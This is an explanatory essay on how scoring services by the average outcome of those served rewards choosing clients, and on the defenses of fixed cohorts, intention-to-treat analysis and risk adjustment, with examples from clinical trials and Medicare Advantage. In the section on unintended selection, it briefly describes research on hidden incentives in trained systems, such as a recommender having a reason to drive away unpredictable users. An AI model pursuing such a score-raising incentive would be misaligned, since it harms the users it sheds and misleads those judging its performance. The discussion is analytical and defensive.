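# Fixed cohorts, intention-to-treat, risk adjustment and counterfactual baselines as defenses against choosing whom to serve

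## How an average over the people served rewards choosing them

A population-shaping incentive is a reward for changing who belongs to a group instead of improving the outcome of anyone in it. It arises wherever someone judges a service by the average outcome of the people it serves. Governments compare schools by exam results, and funders compare training centers by what their trainees go on to earn. The score depends partly on how well the service treats people and partly on who those people are. The served population is everyone whose outcome counts toward the score at a given time, and the service often has a good deal of control over who is in it.

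This problem arose in clinical trials, job-training programs and health insurance, where three main defenses emerged: counting everyone on a list fixed in advance, correcting the score for the kind of people the service takes, and scoring only the difference the service makes. The arithmetic behind the problem is simple and can mislead even when nobody has behaved badly.

### Splitting a change in the mean

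*The Illusion of Wage Growth* (Crust, Daly and Hobijn, 2020) starts with the example of a small restaurant whose owner pays herself $75,000 a year and each of two servers $27,000, so average pay is $43,000. When the pandemic arrives, she lays off both servers, and average pay rises to $75,000 even though nobody gets a raise.

The same thing happened in the American economy in the spring of 2020. Median weekly earnings of full-time workers rose 10.4% over the year to the second quarter, largely because low-wage workers had lost their jobs in disproportionate numbers and the series leaves out people without a job. Among those who worked full-time all year, growth was almost 8 percentage points lower, and it had slowed since the end of 2019. The series is a median, but losing low earners raises a mean too. Crust and colleagues warned that the effect would reverse in the recovery, when returning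 low-wage workers would hold down measured growth. Similarly, a service that starts taking harder cases can expect them to hold down its average.

Economists who study productivity have an exact way to separate the two effects, because the average productivity of an industry changes both when firms improve and when firms open or close. The version in Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, works just as well for people. Sort everyone into stayers, leavers and entrants. Let the stayers average $S$ at the start and $S'$ at the end. The leavers averaged $L$ and made up a share $\ell$ of the starting group; the entrants average $E'$ and make up a share $e$ of the final group. The starting mean is $M = S + \ell(L - S)$, the final mean is $M' = S' + e(E' - S')$, and subtracting one from the other gives

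$$M' - M = (S' - S) + e(E' - S') + \ell(S - L).$$

The outcome effect is $S' - S$, the change in the mean among people who were there throughout. The rest of the change in the overall mean is the membership effect. Departures raise the mean only if the leavers scored below the stayers at the start, and arrivals raise it only if the newcomers score above the stayers at the end. In the restaurant example, the outcome effect is zero and the membership effect is two-thirds of $48,000, or $32,000, which is the whole increase.

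The choice of comparison group affects how much of the change in an average is attributed to turnover. Older methods compared both entrants and leavers with a single benchmark, such as the earlier period's average. Suppose all firms in an industry are identical and their productivity grows at the same rate, while a few close and a few open. Turnover contributes nothing to growth, yet comparing the new firms with the earlier average credits them with part of it. Melitz and Polanec found that such errors accounted for up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth in Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000. An auditor who compared a school's new pupils with last year's average could likewise mistake the school's improvement for selection.

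Versions of this split appear in many sciences. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces the demographer's comparison of death rates, the economist's comparison of wages between groups and the biologist's account of evolutionary change to one identity. In that identity, the change in a mean equals the changes in shares weighted by the old values, plus the changes in values weighted by the new shares. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, derives a similar split for language models, where a model at least as good as another on every kind of task can have a lower average because its users bring it harder tasks.

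Frank notes that the split only describes a change. A causal reading needs further assumptions, and a large membership effect does not prove that anyone chose the members. For example, in *Age-specific reproduction in female pied flycatchers*, the disappearance of less successful females explained about as much of the variation in nest success as did age-related changes within individual birds.

### A hundred people

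Suppose a service has 100 people. While it serves them, 80 score 8 and 20 score 3 on some measure of how well they are doing, so the mean is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0. The manager could raise the mean to 7.5 by improving the service until everyone scores half a point higher. Dropping the 20 low scorers would raise it to 8.0, even though none of the remaining 80 would be better off. The increase from dropping them equals their share of the group multiplied by the gap between their score and that of the people who stay, or 0.2 × 5 = 1 point.

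Dropping people has the same effect on a mean as raising them to the average of those who remain. Probably no service could raise the 20 people from 3 to 8, but a service that drops them gets the same plain average as if it had.

How much the 20 lose depends on how they would do without the service, which the score does not measure. *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) gives each person two possible outcomes, $Y_1$ with the service and $Y_0$ without it, so the gain is $Y_1 - Y_0$. Suppose that without the service the 80 would score 7.5 and the 20 would score 2.

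| | Number | Served ($Y_1$) | Unserved ($Y_0$) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scorers | 80 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower scorers | 20 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 |

The service does twice as much for each of the 20 as for each of the 80, yet dropping the 20 raises its published score, the average over the people it serves, by 1.0. The mean over all 100 people, served or not, falls by 0.2 to 6.8. If the 20 had gained nothing from the service, dropping them would have done no harm, but the score would have risen by the same 1.0.

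Cream skimming means choosing people because they will score well, whether or not the service helps them. Some writers reserve the term for picking people who would have done well anyway. Heckman and colleagues apply it to any center that picks people for their effect on its measured performance when it should pick them for their expected long-run benefit. The two usages often cover the same people, but they differ for someone who would score well and also gain a lot from the service.

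The example also shows how the formula can miss selection. Suppose 10 of the 80 are about to deteriorate from 8 to 4, and the service discharges them just before they do. The mean over the remaining 90 is about 6.9; had the 10 stayed, it would have been 6.6. The formula shows no change among the stayers and a small loss from the departures, because the leavers were scoring well when they left. Detecting the selection requires an estimate of how the 10 would have scored had they stayed, or at least a record of how they fared after discharge.

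### How membership can change

The simplest way to raise the average is to refuse applicants who would score below it. Suppose one applicant would score 9 with or without the service, and another would score 6 with it and 2 without it. If the mean is 7.0, admitting the first applicant raises it without helping anyone, while admitting the second lowers it even though that person gains 4 points. Selection can also happen before anyone applies. Heckman and colleagues leave marketing and outreach out of their model, but note that a center's choices about them may affect who applies.

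Delaying entry is a subtler way to raise the average. Their model gives each center a completely new group of candidates every period to avoid the question of when to serve a particular person. Real services have waiting lists and reporting dates, and a hard case that starts the day after the count doesn't lower this period's score. Moving people between periods can even raise both periods' averages. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) shows this in an argument against valuing a population by adding up the average welfare of each generation. Suppose two people with lifetime welfare of 31 and 21 are born in an earlier period, and a third with 11 is born in a later one. The averages are 26 and 11. If the middle person is instead born in the later period and all three are 1 point worse off, the averages rise to 30 and 15, but the mean across all three people falls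 from 21 to 20.

A service can also encourage people to leave. In English schools, this is called off-rolling. Ofsted, the national schools inspectorate, defines it in *Off-rolling* (2019) as removing a pupil from the school's register without a formal permanent exclusion, or encouraging a parent to do so, when the removal mainly serves the school's interests rather than the pupil's. In *Numbers alone can't tell us that off-rolling has taken place*, Dan Owen, who advised Ofsted on inspection policy, called such cases exceptions, though "worryingly widespread". In research for Ofsted by the polling company YouGov (2019), a few teachers spoke of taking pupils off the register only for the duration of an inspection, to improve the absence figures.

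Neglect can raise the average just as much, but more slowly. In Heckman and colleagues' model, a training center chooses how much to spend on each person as well as whom to serve, and it can spend very little on those who lower its average. If the service stops helping the 20 but they stay enrolled, they slip from 3 to 2 and the mean at first falls from 7.0 to 6.8. It reaches 8.0 only when they give up and leave. So neglect benefits the service if they leave before the count, or if the service can wait for a later one.

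Death removes a low score from the average just as departure does. Average utilitarianism, the view that the best population is the one with the highest average welfare, has the same problem. Tarsney and colleagues note that some forms of it favor an earlier death for people whose lives are good but below average.

The last route, creating new members, is open only to those with power over who comes to exist. Adding 100 new people who score 8 to the original 100 raises the mean to 7.5, as much as giving everyone half a point would, but the 20 are still at 3. Tarsney and colleagues point out that adding a life worse than nothing can also lower an average less than adding two lives worth living. If ten people each have welfare 10, adding one person at −1 leaves an average of 9, while adding two people at 1 each leaves 8.5.

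### Selection that nobody intends

This pattern can emerge without anyone deciding whom to get rid of, though in some cases a manager does exactly that.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modeled competing laboratories whose researchers never cheat. The labs differ in their methods, those that publish more are imitated more, and newcomers inherit the habits of the labs that trained them. Methods get worse anyway, because careless work produces more papers. The follow-up paper *Open science and modified funding lotteries* argues that even fewer conditions are required, namely a bottleneck in hiring and promotion and an exploitable metric that helps people get through it.

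Services meet these conditions easily. If one clinic happens to use a long, tedious intake form and the sickest applicants give up halfway through, its average goes up. Its funder may then expand it, and other clinics may copy its procedures, including the form. This has the same effect on who gets treated as if somebody had planned it. The evidence from science supports this only by analogy, since it doesn't measure the effect in services, but the mechanism isn't specific to laboratories.

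*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the incentives of software trained to maximize a score in terms that also suit human organizations. An incentive is *present* if the behavior would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would come to adopt the behavior more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner actually does so. A recommendation system scored on predicting clicks has an incentive to drive away unpredictable users, even if it never does so. Likewise, the incentive to drop the 20 is present as soon as someone adopts the plain average as the score. A conscientious manager may never pursue it, but a change of staff or more pressure for results could alter that even if the scoring rule stays the same.

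A rule against *deliberately* shedding hard cases would therefore miss the clinic with the long form. Removing the reward addresses both deliberate and unintended selection, at least in principle. It does not stop people from leaving. Krueger and colleagues observe of incentives in general that behavior may still occur incidentally when it is no longer rewarded. For most services, some departures are appropriate, since pupils move house and patients recover.

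### Three remedies and how to compare them

A fixed cohort is a group of people listed before service begins, all of whom are counted in the final results, including those who leave. Clinical trials combine it with intention-to-treat analysis, which counts each person's outcome under the treatment they were assigned, even if they didn't receive it.

Risk adjustment allows services to serve different groups of people and corrects for the differences. It uses people's recorded characteristics to predict their outcomes or costs, then adjusts the score or payment for the prediction, so that serving a person likely to score 3 no longer puts a service at a disadvantage. The US government uses risk adjustment to pay the private insurers in Medicare Advantage, a branch of its health program for older people.

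A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the service. A service scored against this baseline gets credit only for the improvement over it, which is what evaluators of job-training programs try to measure.

The same three questions apply to each remedy: which routes it blocks (refusal, delay, encouraged exit, neglect or creation), what information it needs, and who controls that information. A list drawn up after admission, for example, does nothing for the people refused. A fixed cohort needs outcomes for people who left long ago, risk adjustment needs accurate records of how hard each case is, and a counterfactual baseline needs $Y_0$, which nobody can observe for a person while the service is helping them. Often the service itself controls the information, because it keeps the register and writes the case notes.

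## The case for counting everyone on a list fixed in advance

In a clinical trial, a treatment looks better when the patients who do badly on it are left out of the count, and the people running the trial often have some influence over who is left out. Trialists addressed this by combining a fixed cohort with intention-to-treat analysis.

### How trialists came to count everyone

Joseph Bell took this approach, before it had a name, in a whooping cough vaccine trial that he began in Virginia in 1936. *Trial analysis by treatment allocated or by treatment received* (Chalmers, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) quotes his reasoning at length. Bell drew two random groups of children and gave the vaccine to most of one group. Families could refuse it, and families in the other group could get a vaccine elsewhere. He saw no way to keep only the vaccinated children in one group and the unvaccinated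 children in the other without destroying the randomness that made the groups comparable. So he compared the groups as he had drawn them, whatever each child had received.

Random assignment became famous in 1948, when Britain's Medical Research Council reported its trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. The organizers kept the assignments in sealed envelopes, hidden from the doctors who entered patients, so that nobody could steer a promising case toward the new drug. Austin Bradford Hill, who directed the council's statistical unit, said that the envelopes kept bias out of the allocation and had "no other magical virtues". But they prevent bias only when patients are assigned. Hill's best-known articles on trials, from the early 1950s, do not explain what to do when patients later leave their groups.

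Several of his contemporaries had an answer by the end of the decade. The statistician Ian Sutherland told a London symposium in 1958 that "once allocated to treatment, every patient must be accounted for in the results". A year later the epidemiologist Richard Doll considered a patient who dies after entering a trial but before treatment has properly begun. Exclusions of this kind fall only on the treated group, because investigators are tempted to leave out a patient whose drug had no chance to work but not a similar death in the untreated group. Doll also wanted to keep patients who had to stop a drug because of side effects, since whatever made them sensitive to it might also affect their chances of survival.

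In the United States, Louis Lasagna and Paul Meier described a kind of report they often saw, in which 17 patients fail to finish the course, 15 on one regimen and two on the other, and the researchers analyze the 113 who did finish. They warned that this was by no means equivalent to a study that started with 113 patients and lost none. Equal losses can also mislead. The rheumatologist Eric Bywaters pointed out that two groups might lose the same number of patients, one because they got better and stopped coming, and the other because their doctors switched them to the rival drug.

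Bywaters was speaking at a conference that Hill chaired in Vienna in 1959. Peter Armitage, who later co-wrote the history by Chalmers and colleagues, made the fullest argument there. He imagined a comparison of surgery with radiotherapy in cancer patients who all seem fit for an operation. Once surgeons start operating, they will find that some patients are inoperable, but this is much less likely to be discovered in patients who get radiotherapy. Excluding the inoperable patients would therefore remove the sickest people from the surgical group but leave similar patients in the radiotherapy group, so Armitage kept them in.

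He also argued that doctors can choose to attempt surgery but cannot choose whether it succeeds. They will meet inoperable patients in ordinary practice, as they did in the trial, so the whole group for whom they intended surgery is a better guide to what would happen if they generally recommended it. Ralston Paterson, a radiotherapist, said at the same meeting that a cancer trial measures "the result of an intention to adopt one particular treatment policy".

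Hill adopted the idea, with some reluctance, in the 1961 edition of his textbook. He wrote that unless the losses are very few, researchers may have to keep such patients in the analysis and "measure the intention to treat in a given way rather than the actual treatment". In a lecture the next year, he said that selective withdrawals weaken the experiment. In France, Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch were more reluctant than Hill. By Armitage's account, they would support counting by assignment only if the trial's protocol had defined the strategy under study that way, and otherwise regarded departures from the protocol as a sign of poor research.

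The argument was still going on in the letters pages of medical journals when Sackett and Gent (1979) asked which events a trial should count and which treatment to attribute them to. Correspondents disagreed, for example, about whether to attribute an event to a treatment if the patient had already stopped it or switched to the alternative.

### One trial counted three ways

A trial of heart surgery shows how much a result can depend on how patients are counted. Doctors assigned 768 patients to medicine or surgery for stable angina, a recurring chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. In 1992 the statistician David Newell counted the deaths over two years in three ways. Intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were assigned to. Per-protocol analysis counts only those who received their assigned treatment. As-treated analysis counts everyone by the treatment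 they received. Chalmers and colleagues reproduce his figures, in which *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two treatments were equally good.

| Analysis | Deaths, medicine | Deaths, surgery | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | 29 of 373 (7.8%) | 21 of 395 (5.3%) | 0.17 |
| Per-protocol | 27 of 323 (8.4%) | 15 of 369 (4.1%) | 0.018 |
| As-treated | 33 of 349 (9.5%) | 17 of 419 (4.1%) | 0.003 |

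Subtracting one row from another shows which patients did not get their assigned treatment. In the surgical group, 26 patients never had surgery, and six of them died (23%). *What is meant by intention to treat analysis* (Hollis and Campbell, 1999) points out that some patients in this group died before surgeons could operate. Leaving out those deaths makes the mortality of surgery look falsely low. In the medical group, 50 patients had surgery, and two of them died (4%).

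Per-protocol analysis discards both sets of patients. Discarding the 26 assigned to surgery lowers surgery's death rate by about 1.25 points (26/395 × 19 points, the departure term from the formula for splitting a mean). Discarding the 50 assigned to medicine raises medicine's death rate by 0.6 points, because they did better than the patients who remained. Surgery's advantage therefore grows from 2.5 points to 4.3.

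The as-treated count widens the gap to 5.4 points by attributing the six deaths to medicine, even though those patients died without the operation their doctors had planned for them.

Surgery may still have helped. The intention-to-treat figures favor it, but by an amount that chance could easily produce. The other two counts make this uncertain benefit look solid, even though no patient's outcome changed.

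This kind of selection can make a treatment look beneficial when it has no effect. In the Coronary Drug Project, patients who reliably took clofibrate had a much lower death rate over five years than patients who took it poorly, but Hollis and Campbell report that the researchers found a similar difference among patients taking a placebo. People who take their pills as instructed evidently differ from people who don't in some way that affects survival.

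*Statistical Considerations in the Intent-to-Treat Principle* (Lachin 2000) shows that excluding patients after assignment can raise a trial's chance of finding an effect for a useless treatment from 5% to 50% or more. This risk is greater in larger trials, because chance differences between groups shrink as a trial grows but the bias from selective exclusion does not. Comparing the excluded patients with the rest can reveal a difference but can't rule one out, because they may differ in something nobody measured.

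### The deaths missing from the Anturane trial

Lachin traces much of the modern debate to the Anturane Reinfarction Trial, which began in 1975. The drug company Ciba-Geigy tested Anturane, its brand of sulfinpyrazone, in people who had recently had a heart attack. The results it submitted showed 62 cardiac deaths on placebo and 43 on the drug, with *p* = 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. An advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already recommended approving the drug to prevent sudden death in the first six months after a heart attack.

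Robert Temple, who reviewed the application for the FDA, found that the count left out nine people whom the trial's organizers had removed after they died. Eight had been taking Anturane, or were supposed to be, and one was on placebo. Restoring them brought the deaths to 63 on placebo and 51 on Anturane, and *p* rose above 0.2. The drug's apparent reduction in deaths fell from 31% to 19%. In *Data Quality*, Temple (2018) calls the removals "ridiculous".

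None of the reasons for excluding the nine patients sounds ridiculous on its own. Three turned out not to have taken their medicine. The other six had another illness, had entered the trial too long after their heart attack or were ineligible for some other reason. Temple objected that the organizers applied these reasons to patients who were already dead. Knowing the outcome can influence a judgment about eligibility, even when the person making it is trying to be fair.

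The trial group defended its exclusions, and it had a respectable argument. A drug cannot save someone who never took it, and counting that death against the drug makes a real effect harder to see. Sackett had used similar reasoning in a trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone for people at risk of stroke. Because sulfinpyrazone was thought to need a week to act on platelets, his team left out events in the first week of treatment. Sackett (2004), in *Events*, explains that including them would have meant blaming the drug for events it could not control. The team applied the rule to every group in the trial. It also counted events in the six months after a patient withdrew against that patient's treatment, so that nobody could improve a treatment's record by withdrawing patients who were getting worse.

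The Anturane organizers also had a seven-day rule, which did little harm. It excluded 19 deaths on placebo and 14 on the drug because they occurred in the first week of treatment or more than a week after the patient had stopped. Restoring these as well brings the totals to 82 and 65, a reduction of 21%, with *p* = 0.16. This general rule based on timing removed deaths from both groups roughly in proportion to how many occurred in each, whereas the case-by-case removals took eight from one group and one from the other.

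Even so, Sackett came to advise against excluding any events after assignment, which he called "a very risky strategy". He recommended recruiting enough patients to outweigh the effect of events that the treatment could not have prevented. His own team had put the excluded events back into the analysis of the stroke trial and found that sulfinpyrazone still did not work and that aspirin's benefit grew.

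Temple found a further problem that a closed list of patients does not solve. The most striking claim for Anturane concerned sudden deaths in the first six months. The company reported 24 on placebo and six on the drug, but after Temple had reviewed about half of all the deaths, the counts were 18 and 11. The organizers had tended to call a death sudden if the patient was on placebo and something else if the patient was on Anturane, even when the circumstances were very similar. Temple did this review alone and knew which treatment each patient had received, so it was also open to bias. The restored deaths are stronger evidence, because counting them requires no judgment about cause. The FDA rejected the application in April 1980, and Temple says the agency now prefers to count deaths from all causes, or at least all cardiovascular deaths.

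### What the closed list does, and what random assignment adds

A trial has two safeguards. The list of participants is closed, so nobody who does badly can be left out of the result. Someone other than the party being evaluated also randomly assigns people to groups, so the groups start out alike. A school or clinic that must answer for a fixed list of people usually has only the first safeguard.

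Suppose the funder of the same 100-person service writes down all 100 names on the first day and averages their outcomes at the end of the year. Dropping the 20 low scorers, who fall from 3 to 2 without the service, now lowers the score from 7.0 to 6.8, whereas it raised the plain average to 8.0.

The same reasoning works for any one person. Someone who would score $Y_1$ with the service and $Y_0$ without it adds $Y_1/n$ to the average of a list of $n$ people if they stay and $Y_0/n$ if they go. Dropping them therefore changes the score by

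$$-\frac{Y_1 - Y_0}{n},$$

which is that person's gain from the service, divided by $n$, with a minus sign. This may be the best argument for a fixed list as a scoring rule. The service loses exactly as much as the person does, and nobody has to estimate the gain beforehand, because the loss shows up in the outcome of whoever left. A patient who has recovered and has nothing more to gain can leave without affecting the score.

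The fixed list deals with neglect in the same way. If the service stops helping the 20 but keeps them enrolled, its score drops to 6.8 and stays there even after they give up and leave. The list also reveals when a service discharges ten people just before they deteriorate, because their later scores still count, as long as somebody records them.

But if the service turns the 20 away before the funder writes down the names, its list has 80 people and its score is 8.0. It can also keep the 20 waiting until the next list opens.

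A closed list does not make two services comparable either. A second service could treat people exactly as well as the first but have 50 of the higher scorers and 50 of the lower. Its average score would be 5.5, compared with 7.0 at the first service. But its people would gain an average of 0.75 points each, compared with 0.6 at the first, because the lower scorers benefit more.

Random assignment provides the missing comparison. Suppose the funder randomly assigns 100 of 200 applicants to the service, and both halves have the same mix of people. The half without the service averages 6.4. If the service helps everyone assigned to it, the difference is 7.0 − 6.4 = 0.6, which is the true average gain. If the service drops the 20, the difference shrinks to 0.4. Refusing people at the start has the same effect as dropping them later, because the draw has already put them on the list.

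A per-protocol comparison would reward the service for dropping them. The 80 who remain average 8.0, 1.6 points above the half without the service, but each has gained only half a point.

### The objection that assignment is not treatment

The biochemist Richard Feinman thought intention-to-treat analysis was close to irrational. "Why would you include in your data people who are not in the experiment?" he asked, in a passage quoted by Chalmers and colleagues. Lewis Sheiner and Donald Rubin made a more technical objection. By Lachin's summary, they argued that a treatment's effect in people who take it matters most, and that an intention-to-treat analysis gives a biased estimate of that effect.

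They are right that it answers a different question. In the example, the intention-to-treat difference after the service drops the 20 is 0.4, but the people it still serves gain 0.5. Someone deciding whether to enroll, and determined to stay, would want to know the 0.5. Hollis and Campbell describe a case where the effect of full compliance was the right target. Researchers gave women folic acid tablets to predict the effect of adding folic acid to food, and left out the 14% who didn't comply. People can forget a tablet more easily than they can avoid an ingredient in food, so Hollis and Campbell thought the exclusion was appropriate and objected only to the researchers calling the result intention-to-treat.

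For a performance score, though, the effect of assignment is often the right thing to measure. A funder pays for a service that has to keep people as well as help them, and a clinic that drives away a fifth of its patients has failed those patients. Armitage's argument about surgery also applies, because the funder can only choose whether to send people to the clinic and has to accept the results for everyone it sends.

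Evaluators can sometimes recover the effect of treatment without excluding anyone. Dividing the 0.4 by the share who were served, 0.8, gives 0.5, the gain among those served. This works if being assigned and then dropped has no effect on people, and if nobody in the other half obtains the service. Chalmers and colleagues accept adjustments for non-adherence as a secondary analysis, with the intention-to-treat result as the main one.

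Including people who stopped treatment can hide a real effect, but it doesn't always. Lachin describes a trial of tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in which 384 of 663 patients stopped treatment early because of side effects, mainly mild liver toxicity. The researchers kept following them and assessed 612 patients at 30 weeks. At a daily dose of 120 mg, the analysis that included patients who had stopped treatment found an improvement of 1.99 points over placebo on a test of cognition (*p* = 0.008). Among those who completed treatment as planned, the improvement was 1.77 points, which was not statistically significant with so few patients left (*p* = 0.12).

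At 160 mg, the completers seemed to do much better, improving by 5.31 points compared with 2.18 in the full analysis. The extra improvement might come from taking the drug for the whole period, or from the kind of patient who can tolerate it. Lachin argues that we cannot separate these two explanations from the data.

The objection is harder to answer in a non-inferiority trial, where researchers try to show that a new treatment is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin. In an ordinary trial, patients who stop treatment make the groups look more alike, so the benefit of an effective treatment is harder to show. *Inconsistent Definitions for Intention-To-Treat in Relation to Missing Outcome Data* therefore describes the intention-to-treat estimate as conservative in trials designed to show superiority. In a non-inferiority trial, groups that look more alike make it easier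 to conclude that the new treatment is within the margin.

Suppose an old drug cures 80% of patients, a new one cures 60%, and 40% recover with no treatment. The regulator will accept a new drug whose cure rate is up to 12 points lower. If everyone takes their pills, the gap is 20 points and the new drug fails. If half of each group stops taking them immediately and recovers at the untreated rate, the cure rates become 60% for the old drug and 50% for the new one. Leaving aside uncertainty in the estimates, the gap is now 10 points and the inferior drug passes.

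A funder comparing a cheap service with an expensive one could make the same mistake. If most people on both lists drop out in the first month, the two averages will be close regardless of how good the services are, and the cheap one will look just as good.

Restricting the analysis to people who followed the protocol does not reliably fix this, because it brings back the selection that random assignment was meant to prevent. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, warns that such exclusions can introduce bias, particularly when the rate of non-adherence or the reasons for it differ between the groups. Preventing the departures is better. Newell knew a surgeon who assigned patients to groups by tossing a sterilized coin in the operating theater, after opening the patient's abdomen and confirming the diagnosis. The time between assignment and treatment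 was so short that hardly anyone could drop out.

### Saying in advance which effect is wanted

Regulators have since tried to settle such disputes by making researchers state their question more exactly. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, issued E9(R1), an addendum to its statistical guideline. ICH (2020) requires the analysis to match an *estimand*, a precise description of the treatment effect the trial is meant to estimate. The description must cover intercurrent events, which are things that happen after treatment starts and affect the outcome or its meaning. For example, a patient may stop the drug or switch to another, or may die, in which case there is no later outcome to measure.

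The addendum, written for drug trials, offers five strategies for handling these events. The strategies also give different scores to the service that drops its 20 low scorers.

| Strategy | How the 20 count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | By their actual outcome after leaving, 2 | 6.8 |
| Composite | As failures, here given a score of 0 | 6.4 |
| Hypothetical | By the outcome they would have had if they had stayed, 3 | 7.0 |
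| While on treatment | By their last outcome before leaving, 3 | 7.0 |
| Principal stratum | Not at all, if only the other 80 would have stayed in any case | 8.0 |

The treatment-policy strategy is another name for intention-to-treat, which ICH links to the effect of a treatment policy. The composite strategy also has a precedent. In Vienna, the epidemiologist John Knowelden suggested counting patients who had to stop a treatment as failures of that treatment.

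All five strategies can answer sensible questions in a drug trial, but three are unsafe for scoring a service that can itself cause the departures. The hypothetical and while-on-treatment strategies give the service 7.0, the same as if it had kept everyone, so it loses nothing by dropping people. The principal-stratum strategy rewards it for dropping people as much as the plain average does. The composite strategy does deter dropping people, but it also penalizes harmless departures, so a clinic scored this way might hold on to patients who have recovered.

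So the framework makes the choice explicit but doesn't dictate it, and reviewers still choose differently. In some cancer trials, patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which makes the drug look less effective than it is. Companies have proposed estimating what would have happened without the switching. According to *Is Intention to Treat Still the Gold Standard*, IQWiG and NICE, the German and English agencies that assess new treatments, appear to disagree about whether to accept such estimates.

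The E9(R1) addendum had a gap on non-inferiority trials from the start. When ICH circulated a draft, the European drug industry's association, EFPIA (2018), objected that data from patients who had stopped treatment would probably bias these trials toward finding no difference, so the treatment-policy strategy seemed wrong for them. Lynggaard (2024) cites European advice to choose an estimand suited to non-inferiority comparisons. In November 2025 Europe's medicines regulator, the EMA, published a draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence that brings in estimands and would replace its guidance from 2000 and 2005. Regulators are still adopting the addendum, as Taiwan's did in April 2026.

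In a list of questions asking ICH to clarify parts of the addendum, a working group on putting estimands into practice reports a view that only the treatment-policy strategy covers events nobody foresaw, because it counts everyone by their eventual outcome (EIWG, 2025). On this view, the other four strategies require researchers to name in advance each kind of event they will handle. Covering unforeseen events matters even more for a performance score than for a drug trial, because a service under pressure to drop hard cases has a reason to look for ways to remove them that nobody foresaw when the rule was written.

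## The case for adjusting scores and payments for who is served

A funder can fix the list of people in a one-year program, but nobody can fix the membership of a health insurer, because people turn 65, move away, die, or switch to a plan that covers their doctor. In 2025, 34.9 million people belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, and for 2026 the average person could choose from 39 plans, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the annual report of MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Judging an insurer on everyone it covered on some past date would mean holding it responsible for care that its rivals now manage. Locking members in would take away their best protection against a bad plan, which is the ability to leave it.

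Risk adjustment leaves people free to join and leave a service, but changes how much the service gains from serving each of them. If the payments follow expected costs closely enough, an insurer has no financial reason to prefer healthy people to sick ones.

Risk adjustment lets sick people pay the same premium as everyone else while their insurers receive enough to cover their treatment. At a flat rate, a plan that enrolled only the sickest people would struggle to stay in business, and one that enrolled only healthy people would earn excess profits at the program's expense, according to *Risk Adjustment in Medicare Advantage* (2024), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Insurers could instead charge sick people more, but then someone with cancer might face a premium of $60,000, an example from *Selection in Health Insurance Markets and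 Its Policy Remedies* (Geruso and Layton, 2017). People want insurance against having to pay such a premium if they get sick, as well as against this year's medical bills.

Risk adjustment also addresses a kind of selection that can't be detected by comparing plans' members. Geruso and Layton imagine two identical plans that both cover cancer treatment badly because each insurer fears attracting expensive patients. People choose between the plans roughly at random, so each gets its share of cancer patients and an auditor comparing their members would find nothing wrong, even though nobody can buy good cancer coverage. Paying plans more for cancer patients removes the reason for the bad coverage and makes services for the sick worth offering. Aetna, for example, launched plans for 2016 aimed at people with diabetes in the Affordable Care Act's insurance markets.

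### From records to expected outcomes

An analyst starts with a reference group for which both characteristics and outcomes are on record, and fits a model that predicts one from the other. The usual choice is a linear regression,

$$\hat{Y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k,$$

where each $x$ is a recorded characteristic, such as an age band or an earlier diagnosis, and each $b$ is the average difference it makes to the outcome when the other characteristics stay the same. Putting a person's characteristics into the equation gives that person's expected outcome, $\hat{Y}$.

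The analyst scores a service by averaging $Y - \hat{Y}$, the observed outcome minus the expected one, over the people it serves. The government predicts each member's cost and pays the insurer that amount, regardless of the actual cost. An insurer that treats someone for less than predicted keeps the difference, so it still has a reason to avoid waste.

How well risk adjustment works depends heavily on which characteristics it includes. Before 2000, Medicare adjusted its payments to private plans only for demographics such as age, sex and whether a person lived in an institution, which explained about 1% of the variation in individual spending. The plans received no more for a sick 70-year-old than for a healthy one. Their members were healthier than average, and CMS cites research showing that the plans increased Medicare's total spending.

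In 2000 the agency added each person's most serious hospital diagnosis to the formula, which raised the explained share to 5.5%. But a plan that kept patients out of the hospital by caring for them well was then paid less, because its patients appeared healthier. Since 2004 the formula has also used diagnoses from outpatient visits. The first version to do so explained about 10%.

### One man's payment

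The current formula, the CMS-HCC (hierarchical condition category) model, uses one year's diagnoses to predict the next year's spending. CMS sorts about 74,000 diagnosis codes into 266 disease categories, 115 of which affect payment. Each unrelated disease adds to the prediction, but among related diseases only the most severe one counts.

CMS estimated the weights from the records of about 29 million people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service directly. It then divided the dollar amounts by the average predicted cost of $10,402.85 a year, so a risk score of 1 means average spending. CMS gives a worked example of a 74-year-old man who lives at home, has Medicare and full Medicaid benefits, and has diabetes, heart failure and a recent heart attack.

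| Characteristic | Weight | Predicted yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Male, aged 70–74 | 0.626 | $6,512 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.186 | $1,938 |
| Heart failure | 0.406 | $4,220 |
| Heart attack | 0.493 | $5,128 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.183 | $1,905 |
| Total | 1.894 | $19,703 |

The last weight is there because the two diseases cost more together than the sum of what each costs alone. The man also has unstable angina, which adds nothing because a heart attack is a more severe form of the same disease. His cough, bruised hand and sprained wrist add nothing either, because they are poor predictors of next year's spending.

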